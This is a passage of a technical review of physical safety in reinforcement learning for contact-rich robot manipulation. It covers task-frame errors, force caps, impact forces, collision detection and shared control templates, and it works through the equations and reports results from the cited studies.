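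Brown and colleagues report how often a peg breaks, which comes close to measuring harm to the workpiece, but they count a "break" whenever a force reading exceeds a threshold of 10 newtons in simulation or 20 on the real arm. On the real arm, they estimate force from the joint torques a thousand times a second and smooth the readings with a running average. If each new reading has a weight of 0.08, as their setting suggests, the average would reach only about two-thirds of the true peak of a 28-millisecond impact. Smoothing removes sensor noise, but it also understates forces that do damage quickly.

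Harm to the robot gets less attention. The study of Leo unusually estimated gearbox fatigue and time to failure as well as counting falls, though in simulation.

Standards such as ISO/TS 15066 limit the force and speed of collaborative robots around people. Some studies of robotic massage and bathing assess the physical safety of the person being touched, and one study of robot-assisted dressing asked people to rate how safe they felt on a seven-point scale. But the most common tasks in the survey are assembly and insertion, where a low contact force is mainly evidence that the parts are safe and gives little indication of what would happen if someone put a hand between them.

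Zhang and colleagues also note that public datasets rarely match force recordings with a high sampling rate to labelled failures, and rarely include near misses. It is therefore easier to count how often a robot exceeded 20 newtons than to establish whether 20 newtons was the right limit.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

The survey divides the field into *safe exploration*, which reduces unsafe actions during learning, and *safe execution*, which keeps a robot within its limits once it is in use. Elsewhere it describes them as learning before contact and learning during contact. That second description does not fit the cutting robot, which was already in contact when it explored by making trial cuts.

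The division between training and execution affects how to read published results. Brown and colleagues' peg-breaking rates and the forces plotted for the cutting robot both came from policies that had finished learning, so they are evidence only about execution. Low figures do not rule out many hard blows during training.

Zhang and colleagues call exploration the most safety-critical phase, and they see a weakness in each of the two main kinds of guarantee. Some learning methods limit the expected harm or the probability of a violation. A limit on the average still allows rare accidents. For example, ninety-nine contacts at 1.5 newtons and one at 316 newtons average less than 5 newtons. Such guarantees also become unreliable when conditions change, such as when a robot that practised on cucumbers is given a carrot.

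Other methods check or correct each command as the robot runs. They can give hard guarantees, but usually only by assuming the worst case for anything unknown. Contact makes these guarantees harder to prove because the equations of motion change abruptly when the hand touches or leaves a surface, and a proof that holds before the change may fail after it. Caution also limits what the robot can learn. If a table's height is known only to within a centimetre, the robot has to slow down a centimetre early on every approach, so it never tries some of the commands it could have learned from.

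## How firm is the guarantee in the specified directions?

The cutting policy's only output was the downward force, so it could not change the programmer's setpoints for the other five directions, however little it had learned and however much noise the designer added. This guarantee covers every action the policy could choose, but it applies only to the commands. The knife's actual path and sideways force also depend on the controller, the contact and the position of the task frame.

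### A fixed command is not a fixed motion

Padalkar and colleagues used impedance control, so an entry such as "velocity 0" held the hand in place like a spring. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a sideways force of 5 newtons moves the knife 5 millimetres off its line.

The entry does not limit the force either. If the clamp stops the knife 3 centimetres before the end of its sawing stroke, the commanded position still continues to the end, and the spring presses the blade against the clamp with 30 newtons.

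Errors also occur when the robot has nothing to learn. In *Automatic Derivation of an Optimal Task Frame*, a team at KU Leuven had a UR10e arm repeat seven contact tasks that people had demonstrated, with all desired motions and forces fixed in advance. In a drawing task, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.5 millimetres in position and 2.1 newtons in force. When the arm turned a hinged tabletop, the force error was 4.0 newtons, falling to 1.8 newtons at a quarter of the speed.

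### When the formalism's assumptions fail

The formalism assumes rigid bodies, frictionless contact, a simple force controller, and control that needs only forces and velocities, not masses or accelerations. It also requires the frame to stay valid over time, so that a force direction does not become a motion direction partway through the task. Padalkar and colleagues call these assumptions "partially satisfied" for cutting.

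When the bodies in contact are not rigid, force directions and motion directions are no longer clearly separate. The Leuven team's example is a bottle opener, which has to turn and apply a moment in the same direction as it bends the cap. The contact then absorbs power, which the formalism's reciprocity condition rules out. The force error in this task was 7.4 newtons, nearly twice the average force the robot was supposed to apply.

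Friction links the learned direction to the specified ones. If a pad presses on a board with 20 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction resists the slide with 10 newtons. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the pad lags a centimetre behind its commanded position. If the policy doubles the push, the lag doubles, even though the setpoint for the slide has not changed. A hard enough push could stall a knife. The stopping condition in the cutting task depended on the sawing distance, so if the robot measured that distance at the knife, a stalled stroke would not end.

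Conkey and Hermans (2018), in *Learning Task Constraints from Demonstration for Hybrid Force/Position Control*, used a Baxter robot to slide a plastic ball over sandpaper. When the force axis pointed straight down, the robot tracked the downward force well but strayed far from its path. When they aligned the axis with the force a person had applied in a demonstration, the path error became small. This axis leaned slightly in the direction of motion because the person had unconsciously pushed against friction.

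Simple force control can fail on contact. Conkey and Hermans raised a table 3 centimetres above its demonstrated height and tried a standard controller that responds to the current force error and to the accumulated error. The controller became unstable at all three approach speeds, and they had to stop it. They restored stability by scaling down the accumulated error whenever it would have pulled the hand off the table, but a steady force error of about 1.5 newtons remained at the highest speed. Their own method, which changes gradually from position control to force control instead of switching all at once, made stable contact at every speed.

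The same robot stirred inside a bowl, where the direction of the contact force keeps changing. With a fixed frame, control became unpredictable as soon as the hand moved along the force axis. Conkey and Hermans ended those runs because they feared damaging the robot and its force sensor. The robot completed the task when the frame turned to follow the demonstrated force.

### A frame tilted by five degrees

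Suppose that a programmer has set up the whiteboard task with a frame that is 5 degrees off, so that the z-axis leans back against the direction of the stroke. A learned push of 20 newtons along this axis splits into two parts:

20 cos 5° ≈ 19.9 N into the board, and 20 sin 5° ≈ 1.7 N along it.

If friction does not absorb the second part, it shifts the pad by 1.7 millimetres at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. This shift is harmless, but the force causing it grows in proportion to the push. If the policy applies 200 newtons, 17 newtons act in a direction that the programmer thought was fixed. The disturbance in the specified directions is therefore limited only if the learned force is limited.

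The tilt also turns a specified motion into a force. A slide of 10 centimetres along the tilted x-axis ends

100 mm × sin 5° ≈ 8.7 mm

behind the surface of the board. If a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre holds the pad to that path, the pad presses about 9 newtons harder by the end. For a rigid arm and surface with a combined stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the figure is 436 newtons. A force controller along z would back the pad off and remove most of this extra force, provided the slide was slow enough. It could not help if the frame were turned about the z-axis instead and the pad ran into the raised rim of the board. Both x and y are motion directions, so the pad would press on the rim with about 9 newtons, and no part of the specification would regulate that force.

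The Leuven team tilted a table by 5 degrees in the drawing task without changing the frame. The force error rose from 2.1 to 3.8 newtons and the position error from 5.5 to 8.1 millimetres. They then computed a new frame from the robot's own recording of that run, which cut the errors to 0.6 newtons and 2.9 millimetres. Both errors are lower than before the tilt, probably because the robot's recording contains no calibration errors between the demonstration setup and the robot.

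Their controller treats all three translations alike, so rotating the frame alone does not affect it. In a drawer-opening task, they rotated the frame by 17.7 degrees and the errors stayed about the same. A partial specification lacks this protection because it treats the axes differently by design.

The frame's origin also matters. One task was to guide a five-wheeled tool along a curved edge while pressing with about 50 newtons. When the team moved the origin by 23.4 millimetres, some of the wheels lost contact. A 50-newton force acting 23.4 millimetres from the expected point produces an unplanned moment of up to 1.2 newton-metres. The average force error barely changed, from 10.1 newtons before the move to 9.4 after it, so someone checking only that average would have missed the failure.

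### Coupling through the arm itself

Even with a perfect frame, a push in one direction can move the hand in another, because the arm's inertia is not the same in all directions. Take an arm that moves in a horizontal plane and has two links, each a metre long with a one-kilogram mass at its far end. The first link points along y, and the elbow is bent by 30 degrees. If J is the matrix that converts joint velocities into hand velocities and M is the arm's inertia matrix, a force F at the hand gives it an acceleration of

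a = J M⁻¹ Jᵀ F.

A push of 20 newtons along y accelerates the hand at 8.0 metres per second squared along y and 6.9 along x. While the hand rests against a surface, the surface's reaction force cancels the push, so the hand accelerates in neither direction. If contact breaks, the hand accelerates in both directions, and the position controller for x starts to correct the sideways motion only after an error has appeared. A controller with a good model of the mass matrix M can cancel the coupling between x and y in advance, but the formalism does not include masses.

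### Two criticisms of hybrid control

In 1990, Joseph Duffy criticized the mathematics of hybrid control because the choice of units can determine whether two motions count as orthogonal. Suppose one body turns at 1 radian per second while advancing along its axis at 1 metre per second, and another turns at the same rate while retreating at 1 metre per second. The dot product of their motions is 1 − 1 = 0, so they count as orthogonal. If the speeds are given in millimetres per second, the dot product is 1 − 1,000,000 = −999,999, so the same motions no longer count as orthogonal.

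The criticism is correct, but it has little effect on an ordinary task frame, because a switch for each axis only keeps or discards a component, and a change of units rescales the components without mixing them. The problem arises when engineers use ordinary projection to compute the two sets of directions for a more complicated contact. Later methods avoid it by using the power that a wrench delivers to a twist.

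Chae An and John Hollerbach found a more practical problem in 1987. In some postures, the control law of Raibert and Craig was unstable on an arm with rotary joints. The law converts a position error ΔX into joint corrections J⁻¹(I − S) ΔX, where S marks the force directions. For small joint errors δ and equal gains k at every joint, the motion without damping follows

δ̈ = −k M⁻¹ P δ, with P = J⁻¹(I − S) J.

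If M⁻¹P has a negative eigenvalue, the controller makes some errors grow. For the two-link arm above, with position control along x and force control along y, one eigenvalue is −0.29. The hand would move further and further from its setpoint along x, the specified direction, however well the programmer had chosen that setpoint.

William Fisher and Shahid Mujtaba replied in 1992 that the fault lay in the formula and not in hybrid control. Using J⁻¹ demands a correction that leaves the hand's y-position unchanged, although the position controller has no business with y. They replaced it with a pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest joint movement that corrects x:

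P = ((I − S)J)⁺ (I − S)J.

The eigenvalue for the same arm becomes +0.19. With equal gains, this version of P never produces a negative eigenvalue, so the specified direction is stable in this respect. Delays and stiff contacts can still cause problems.

### Frames computed from demonstrations

Programmers traditionally placed the frame by judgement. The Leuven method computes it from recordings of the motion and the contact force. To find the origin, it looks for the point p that moved least. If ω_i and v_i are the angular and linear velocity at instant i, it minimises the average of

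‖v_i + ω_i × p‖².

For a door, the point p lies on the hinge. The same calculation with forces and moments finds the point through which the contact force passes. The method also finds the points where the velocity and the moment varied least, as alternatives. It then keeps the less uncertain candidates and averages the motion and force points, weighted by their certainty. The axes come from the main directions of the recorded motions and forces.

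The team compared the computed frames with ones they had chosen as experts, using five demonstrations per task. The last column shows how much of a 20-newton push would act sideways if the push's axis were off by the angle in the second column.

| Task | Angle between frames | Distance between origins | Leak from a 20 N push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a hinged tabletop | 2.3° | 4.5 mm | 0.8 N |
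| Aligning a peg with a hole | 2.6° | 27.5 mm | 0.9 N |
| Opening a bottle | 12° | 26.2 mm | 4.2 N |
| Opening a drawer | 1.3° | 168 mm | 0.5 N |
| Drawing | 3.7° | 8.9 mm | 1.3 N |
| Following a flat contour | 6.2° | 2.0 mm | 2.2 N |
| Following a 3-D contour | 3.2° | 8.2 mm | 1.1 N |

The large distance for the drawer matters little, since every point of a body that slides without turning has the same velocity. The team also points out that the expert's frame is not necessarily the better one. But two careful choices of frame normally differ by a few degrees, so a 5-degree tilt is a realistic error. The method also computes one frame for a whole stretch of contact, with its origin and axes each fixed to the tool or to the surroundings. The team says freely moving frames would suit cutting but leaves them to future work.

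### Frames predicted by a policy

Yang and colleagues' policy uses camera images to predict a new frame orientation at every step, along with a control mode for each axis: 0 for force control, 1 for soft position control and 4 for stiff position control. The soft mode replaces the zero-force entries of the classical formalism. Nothing corrects the hand's position in a direction with zero force and zero stiffness, so switching to that mode before contact causes failures.

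On a real arm, 94 of 100 trials succeeded, including some in which a person deliberately disturbed the robot. Four of the six failures were due to excessive force caused by a misaligned frame. Yang and colleagues do not report how many degrees the frames were misaligned.

A person still sets the size of the target force and the policy chooses only its direction, so a bad prediction cannot increase the commanded force. In an earlier version of the method, the target for wiping was 4 newtons, so the commanded push was 4 newtons in whichever direction the policy chose. This limit applies only to the force command. If the policy mistakes the direction into the board for a stiff position axis, the contact force depends on the position target, which the policy also predicts. At that version's stiff setting of 200 newtons per metre, a target 5 centimetres behind the board produces 10 newtons.

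The earlier version also came with a proof that the contact force converges to the target against a springlike surface, and that the hand approaches at a steady speed if contact is lost, instead of accelerating without limit. The proof takes the direction of the force from the policy, so it does not establish that the direction is right. That version predicted 16 steps at a time, at ten steps per second, so the last prediction in each batch relied on an image about a second and a half old.

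Policies from two other groups learn more of the specification. *Force Policy* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also predicts a frame and a control mode for each axis, but it extracts its training frames from real demonstrations. Yang and colleagues take theirs from simulation, where the exact geometry is known, to avoid errors in that extraction. In *Force2Act* (Murugan, Zhao and Duan, 2026), the policy plans the force as well, relative to the measured force, so the planned force grows with the load. A second, faster policy adjusts the force if the contact changes before the next plan. Because no person fixes the size of the push, this design lacks the limit that still holds in Yang and colleagues' method when the frame is wrong.

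Yang and colleagues train by imitation, so their frame errors come from wrong predictions. A reinforcement learner that explored the frame's orientation would tilt it on purpose. If the exploration noise had a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about one trial in twenty would tilt the frame by more than 10 degrees. In those trials, a 20-newton push would exert at least 3.5 newtons sideways, and a 10-centimetre slide could end 17 millimetres inside the board, even though the programmer's setpoints had not changed.

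## Can contact force be capped along each learned axis?

A frame that is 5 degrees off does little harm while the learned push stays small, and the same is true of most of the failures described so far. The most direct safeguard is a *force cap*, a limit on the commanded force along one axis, whatever the policy outputs. Several groups have built such caps into the controller, below the policy, where exploration noise cannot override them. The caps limit a steady push well, but they do much less to limit the impact when a moving hand first meets a surface.

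### Softer springs

Lowering the stiffness, which many designers try first, does not cap contact force if the policy can choose a distant target. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a target 30 centimetres inside a table still produces 30 newtons.

Other designers let the robot adjust its own stiffness. In work by Berjaoui Tahmaz, Prakash and Kober (2025), in *Impedance Primitive-augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, a policy picks a primitive, such as reaching or pushing, together with a starting stiffness for each axis. The reward favours low values. While the primitive runs, a separate rule changes the stiffness K at the rate

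K̇ = β|ε| − γE,

where ε is the tracking error, E is the energy the joints consume, and β and γ are constants. The hand becomes stiffer when it falls behind its target and softer when the joints work hard.

In simulated lifting, door opening, wiping and tidying, this robot applied less force on average than one with a fixed controller. But Berjaoui Tahmaz and colleagues averaged only over successful runs of trained policies, so the average leaves out failed attempts and everything the robot did while learning. The rule could even raise the force if an obstacle blocks the hand, because the error persists and the stiffness keeps climbing unless the energy term outweighs it.

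### Clipping the position error

A firm limit requires a bound on the error as well as on the stiffness. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, put one in the fastest layer of the controller. SERL is a software package for reinforcement learning on real robot arms. Its policy sends a new target ten times a second, and an impedance controller tracks the target a thousand times a second. Whenever the target lies further than a distance Δ from the hand's measured position, the controller replaces it with a closer one. With stiffness k_p, damping k_d and control frequency f, the spring and damper can then produce a force of at most

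k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f.

The term k_p Δ is the steady push. For a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of 5 millimetres, it is 5 newtons, no matter how far inside the table the policy's target lies. The other term allows for sudden changes. In a single control step the error can at most flip from −Δ to +Δ, which is a rate of change of 2Δf. With a damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre, that term comes to

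2 × 100 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 1,000 N.

So the guaranteed maximum is 1,005 newtons, about two hundred times the steady push. The controller smooths the policy's targets before tracking them, so a full flip within a millisecond should not occur. The low forces seen in practice therefore depend partly on this smoothing, which the formula leaves out.

Luo and colleagues apply the limit Δ in the fast layer, although clipping the policy's commands would be simpler. The fragile pins of a circuit board may call for a Δ of micrometres, and a policy limited to micrometres per command would take far too long to reach the board. In the fast layer, the target can advance by Δ at each of the hundred control steps between two commands, so a Δ of 50 micrometres still lets the policy command targets up to 5 millimetres away. They also decided against relying on a force sensor, because its readings are noisy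 and a force threshold alone does not determine how the robot should move once it reaches the threshold.

The formula bounds the force the controller generates, but the contact force can be higher. While the error is clipped, the spring pulls the hand with a constant force of k_p Δ. In the control law as printed, the damper responds only to changes in the clipped error, so it does not slow the hand. By the earlier impact calculation, a 5-newton pull across a 5-centimetre gap then produces an impact force of about 158 newtons on a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre.

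HIL-SERL, a later system from the same laboratory, uses the same clip for contact tasks. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes training the system to whip a block out of a Jenga tower and to flip an object in a pan. For those two tasks, the policy commands forces and torques directly. The clip offers no protection there because the controller has no spring error to limit.

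### A person who can take over

"Human-in-the-loop" means that an operator watches the training and can take control with a six-axis mouse at any time step. The operator's commands then replace the policy's, and the robot learns from them as it does from demonstrations. Operators step in often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections work best. They warn against long interventions that finish the task for the robot, because these make it overestimate how good its situation is and can destabilise learning.

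The robot practised each of four steps in assembling a computer motherboard for 1 to 2.5 hours, with the clip in place and an operator present. The steps included pushing a memory card and a solid-state drive into their slots, and the computer booted afterwards. This is good evidence that delicate parts can survive such training, though it does not show how much the operator contributed and how much the controller did.

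Corrections can also determine whether the robot learns at all. In *Semantics-to-Contact*, Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on six tasks with chargers, USB plugs and test tubes. HIL-SERL succeeded in 91 per cent of test trials. SERL, which uses demonstrations but no corrections, succeeded in none, although it had completed all 100 insertions in its own circuit-board task. Qiao and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of exploring without someone to correct unsafe or unproductive behaviour. These success rates do not show how many hard contacts the operators prevented.

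An operator can steer a robot away from a bad position but cannot react fast enough to stop an impact. People take about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, and the impact in the earlier example peaked 14 milliseconds after contact. A policy running at ten commands a second sends two or three more commands before the operator can react. The operator also provides less protection as training goes on, since the aim is for them to stop intervening.

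### A cap that shrinks on contact

A fixed force cap low enough for delicate contact makes the arm sluggish in free space, where it needs force to accelerate. Stranghöner and colleagues measured this effect in the first version of SHaRe-RL, with people steering the robot by mouse. Capping the commanded force at a constant 2 newtons lengthened the average connector insertion from 6.5 to 8.7 seconds and cut the success rate from 100 to 78 per cent.

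The system those people did better with has a cap that depends on the measured force. It allows large commands in free space and tightens as soon as the sensor registers contact. Let F_max be the cap in free space and F_t the size of the measured force at step t. The cap at that step is

F_lim = α(F_t) F_max,

where α is a function that equals 1 at zero force and decreases as the force grows.

To find out where the force ends up, suppose that the policy always pushes as hard as it may. Suppose also that the contact is rigid, so that the force measured at the next step equals the force commanded now. Then

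F_{t+1} = α(F_t) F_max.

A hard contact lowers the next cap, the lower cap produces a softer contact, and the softer contact raises the cap again. The force can come to rest only at a value that reproduces itself, the fixed point F\*, where

F\* = α(F\*) F_max.

Whether it does come to rest depends on the slope of the function at that point. If the force is off by a small amount δ_t, then one step later it is off by about

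δ_{t+1} = α′(F\*) F_max δ_t,

where α′ is the derivative of α. The slope is negative, so the force jumps from one side of F\* to the other at each step. The jumps shrink if

|α′(F\*)| F_max < 1,

and grow if the left-hand side exceeds 1. This is the stability condition.

Stranghöner and colleagues use an exponential rule:

α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) e^(−F/θ).

Here α_min is the cap's lower bound as a fraction of F_max, and θ sets how quickly the cap tightens. Once the designer has chosen α_min and the force F\* at which contact should settle, the fixed-point equation determines θ, and the magnitude of the slope is (F\* − α_min F_max)/θ.

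The revised version of the paper caps force at 30 newtons in free space and 5 newtons in contact. Without a floor, θ must be 5/ln 6, or 2.79 newtons, and the magnitude of the slope is 5/2.79 = 1.79, so the condition fails. With a floor of 0.12, which corresponds to 3.6 newtons, θ is 1.70 newtons and the magnitude of the slope is (5 − 3.6)/1.70 = 0.82, so the condition holds.

| Step | Cap with no floor | Cap with a floor of 0.12 |
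|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 N | 30.0 N |
| 2 | 0.0 N | 3.6 N |
| 3 | 30.0 N | 6.8 N |
| 4 | 0.0 N | 4.1 N |
| 5 | 30.0 N | 6.0 N |
| 6 | 0.0 N | 4.4 N |
| 7 | 30.0 N | 5.6 N |
| 8 | 0.0 N | 4.6 N |

Without the floor, the safety mechanism would hammer the part, allowing 30 newtons at every other step. The size of the slope in that case is ln(F_max/F\*), so a rule with no floor is stable only if the free-space cap is less than about 2.7 times the contact force. The first version of SHaRe-RL used milder values, 7 and 2 newtons, but their ratio of 3.5 still exceeds that limit. For 30 and 5 newtons, the floor must be above roughly 0.104 of the free-space cap, or 3.1 newtons, and below 5 newtons, or the rule could not settle at 5.

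In general, a condition on the slope at F\* guarantees convergence only for forces that start close to F\*. For this exponential rule, it guarantees convergence from any starting force, because the function has no other cycles once the fixed point is stable.

### The first value in the sequence

Stranghöner and colleagues describe the mechanism as provably bounding interaction forces during exploration, but the proof covers only the force after contact settles. At first contact the sensor has not yet registered any force, so the cap is still 30 newtons, and it limits only the commanded force. A hand that had accelerated freely over 5 centimetres under 30 newtons would hit the 50,000-newton-per-metre surface with about 387 newtons if nothing damped its motion. The actual controller tracks a velocity and would normally prevent this acceleration, but the proof does not account for the hand's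 speed.

*FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, 2026) measured this kind of overshoot in simulation. A robot arm pushes a plastic gear onto a shaft with 0.4 millimetres of clearance. Each gear has its own breaking force, drawn at random around 38 newtons and hidden from the policy, and a clamp limits the commanded force. In one comparison, Rah and Oh set the clamp 5 newtons below each gear's breaking force, which no real robot would know, and half the gears still broke.

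| Cap on the command | Average peak force | Highest peak force | Gears broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 14.9 N | 20.2 N | none of 200 |
| about 33 N | 33.9 N | 53.8 N | 50% |
| 60 N | 34.6 N | 47.1 N | all of 205 |

With the cap at about 33 newtons, the contact force peaked above 45 newtons in one attempt in twenty. A safe cap must therefore be below the breaking force by more than the overshoot, which an engineer has to measure first. The successful value of 10 newtons came from a language model that was given only a description of the part, including its name and material. The model cannot raise the cap after a failed attempt. Rah and Oh instead raised it by a quarter after each failure when testing gears that had slipped in the gripper, and with one of their two robot hands, 24 out of 25 gears broke.

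Those policies had finished training and acted without exploration noise. With the other hand design, the noise needed to search for the shaft was enough by itself to break 40 of 64 fragile gears, and all nine attempts at reinforcement learning failed. Breakage in these experiments was determined by a simple threshold in a rigid-body simulator, so the exact rates may not carry over to real gears.

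The proof for the shrinking cap also treats each axis separately. With 5 newtons allowed along each of three perpendicular axes, the combined push can reach √3 × 5, or 8.7 newtons. More seriously, contact along one axis does not lower the caps on the others. When a connector rests on the rim of its socket, its vertical cap is low, but its sideways cap stays at 30 newtons until it touches a side wall. Each new wall brings another first contact. Friction and a misplaced frame make the axes even less independent because they carry force from one axis into another.

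Sensor noise directly affects the cap. The first version's readings fluctuated by about 2 newtons either way. In the worked example, a false reading of 2 newtons in free space would cut the cap from 30 newtons to 12 and make the arm sluggish. During a true contact of 5 newtons, readings between 3 and 7 would move the cap between about 8 and 4 newtons. That is still far below 30, but the cap would fluctuate instead of staying at its designed value.

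### How the shrinking cap performed

For the revised version, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop in 20 trials. This is below the free-space cap, so the controller passed on the whole command until contact. The force then took 0.303 seconds to settle. The recurrence with a floor of 0.12 would get close to 5 newtons in about a dozen steps, or about 25 milliseconds if the controller updates 500 times a second, as in the first version. The measured force probably took longer because a real arm and sensor need more than one step to apply and register a new force. A learning policy that issues ten commands a second would act three times before the force settled.

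The main experiment used the connector task described earlier, with its three learned axes and a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. In the first version, the starting position was deliberately 2 centimetres off, plus random errors of several millimetres and about 10 degrees.

An operator can correct the robot during training, as in HIL-SERL, but the mouse moves only the learned axes so that the policy can imitate the corrections. If the connector jams, the operator can use the mouse to shift or turn it but not to lift it, so protection along the vertical axis depends on the cap. Operators may also cause rare failures on purpose so that the policy learns to recover from them. In the first version, human effort took about ten minutes in three hours of training.

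In the revised experiments, the trained SHaRe-RL policy succeeded in 100 per cent of insertions and HIL-SERL in 65 per cent. The comparison used two training runs and 20 evaluation rollouts. A policy with a true success rate of 86 per cent would succeed in all 20 rollouts about one time in twenty, so the results more strongly support a gap between the methods than a true success rate of 100 per cent for SHaRe-RL.

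The first version, with three training runs per method, reported what happened when the team removed parts of the system.

| What the robot learned with | Success |
|---|---|
| Primitives, demonstrations and corrections | 95% |
| The same, but by imitation only | 80% |
| Primitives and demonstrations | 45% |
| Primitives only | 35% |
| Everything except camera images | 10% |
| None of the three | 5% |

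Corrections made the largest difference once the primitives were in place, which fits the results of Qiao and colleagues. In the last row's variant, the policy also had to control the vertical axis and received a different reward, so the drop does not measure the value of the primitives alone. The experiments support the system as a whole as a way of learning, but none of these variants removed the force cap. The evidence for the cap itself comes from the collision trials and the comparison with human operators. During training, the robot also skipped the final press that snaps the connector into place, so exploration never included the step that needs a deliberate hard push.

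### When the arm itself hits something

A cap on contact force at the hand does not limit force on the rest of the arm. If the elbow hits a shelf, a force sensor at the wrist may register almost nothing. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) addresses contact at both the hand and the arm. At the hand, the policy sets the stiffness and damping of an impedance controller. For the arm, the controller compares the robot's momentum with the momentum that its motors and the measured force at the hand should have produced. A mismatch means that something else is pushing on the arm.

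The controller changes its behaviour once the estimated external torque at a joint exceeds 1.5 newton-metres. A collision half a metre from the joint's axis reaches that threshold at 3 newtons, but one 10 centimetres from the axis requires 15 newtons, so contacts close to a joint are harder to detect at that joint.

Detection also takes time. The estimate γ approaches the true outside torque τ according to

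γ̇ = K_I (τ − γ),

and Zhu and colleagues chose a low gain K_I of 1.5 to keep the controller from jittering. If time is in seconds, a sudden torque of 5 newton-metres crosses the threshold only after

ln(5/3.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.24 s.

The response then uses the arm's spare joint. The Franka Panda arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to place its hand in any position and orientation, so the elbow can move while the hand stays where it is. Normally the controller uses this freedom to pull the arm towards a preferred posture. After a collision, it drops the part of that pull that would press the arm against the obstacle. It also compensates for the disturbance at the hand so that the task can continue.

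In the main test, the robot wiped ink off a whiteboard. When a black foam block that the policy had never encountered was present, the policy steered the arm to the right, into a plastic water bottle. The bottle kept its shape with the full method, but with a comparison controller that protected only the hand, the arm pressed nearly three times as hard and visibly squashed it. When a person pushed the arm during wiping, the hand strayed less than a centimetre with the full method, compared with up to 4 centimetres with the other controller.

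The pad itself pressed with about 5 newtons at most. Zhu and colleagues count anything above 40 newtons at the hand as unsafe. They use this threshold to judge results and shape the reward, but the controller does not enforce it. The policy learned entirely in simulation, so the bottle test shows how a trained policy behaves in an unfamiliar situation. It shows that a controller can soften an unexpected collision, but not how hard an arm could hit during exploration before the controller responds.

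### Certified limits of the robot

All of these mechanisms are ordinary software, and a programming error or a faulty sensor can disable them. Many industrial arms also have speed and force limits that run on separate, safety-rated hardware. If the arm exceeds a limit, this hardware triggers a *protective stop*, which halts the arm regardless of what the policy or its controller commands.

The international standard for such robots is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the new edition states requirements for functional safety (the reliability of the protective functions) that were previously implied. Part 1 is for manufacturers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool and the task. A certified arm is therefore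 not automatically safe when it holds a kitchen knife.

A protective stop is a last resort during exploration because it reacts only after the robot has crossed a limit. Its thresholds are also usually set to protect people and machinery rather than something as fragile as a connector pin. Frequent stops interfere with learning too. Stranghöner and colleagues point out that destructive contacts cut episodes short and skew the data the robot learns from.

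A speed limit nevertheless supplies something that a force cap lacks, because the first blow depends on speed. Written with the hand's speed v, the earlier impact formula is

F_peak = v √(mk).

If a 4-kilogram hand hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second would hold the peak force to about 112 newtons, plus whatever the controller adds during the impact. Keeping the first contact below 5 newtons on the same surface would require an approach speed of about 1 centimetre per second.

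## Can the learner be confined to a permitted region?

Keeping a robot's hand clear of an obstacle prevents a collision, whatever speed or force the policy commands. After the cutting study, the same team's *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control Templates* (Padalkar, Quere and colleagues, 2023) proposed geometric limits on motion in the learned directions. A programmer defines a region for the hand, and software moves any target outside it back to the region's edge. In 2024, Padalkar and colleagues applied the method, called RL-SCT, to a task with contact.

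### Templates written for people

Shared control templates were first used to help people with limited movement. EDAN, a research robot at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is an electric wheelchair with a robot arm. Its user can give about three signals at once, through a joystick or skin sensors that measure muscle activity, but the robot's hand moves in six directions. In *Shared Control Templates for Assistive Robotics*, Quere, Hagengruber and colleagues (2020) divided the work between user and software. When pouring a drink, for example, the user decides how fast to move and how much to pour, and the software keeps the bottle from spilling on the way. People poured more than twice as fast with this help. RL-SCT replaces the user with a policy that sends the same three signals.

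A template divides a task into phases. In each phase, an *input mapping* turns the three commands into a motion of the hand, and *active constraints* limit where the hand may go and how it may tilt. The template for pouring from a thermos into a mug has three phases.

| Phase | What the three commands do | Constraints | Next phase begins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | move the thermos along x, y and z | stay upright and above the table | the mug is less than 30 cm away |
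| Tilt | move the thermos along x, y and z | stay above the table; distance to the mug sets the tilt | the tilt passes 1 radian (57°) |
| Pour | one raises or lowers the thermos, two tilt it | stay above the table and the mug; limited tilt | – |

In the last phase, the software combines two of the commands into a single tilting motion. If a person keeps pushing the joystick towards the mug, the thermos moves closer and then tips, and the person often doesn't notice that the mapping has changed.

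An input mapping resembles a partial task-frame specification because the policy supplies some of the motion and the programmer supplies the rest. Active constraints limit the part that the policy supplies, which had no limit in the cutting task. They also differ from a setpoint of zero velocity, which holds the hand wherever it started. Quere (2024), in *Learning and designing shared control skills from demonstrations for assistive robots*, notes that the space a mapping can reach depends on the starting position, whereas an active constraint defines the same region wherever the hand starts.

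### Back to the edge

Let H be the hand's pose, meaning its position and orientation together, and let a be the policy's three commands. At each time step, the template computes

H_wanted = displace(H, map(a)),

H_allowed = project(H_wanted).

The first line applies the input mapping. The second leaves a permitted pose alone and replaces a forbidden one with a pose on the boundary. For a box-shaped region, the projection treats each coordinate separately:

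x_allowed = min(max(x_wanted, x_min), x_max).

Suppose the region runs from −4 to +4 millimetres and the target is at 2. A command to move 5 millimetres to the right would put the target at 7, so the projection sets it to 4. A command to move half a metre to the right also ends at 4. The exploration noise can still come from a bell curve, which has no largest value, but the target cannot leave the region.

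The regions can have other shapes. For grasping a handle, Quere uses a cone that narrows towards the handle, so a user who only pushes forward slides along the inside of the cone to the right spot. A constraint can also make one quantity depend on another, as when the distance to the mug determines the tilt of the thermos.

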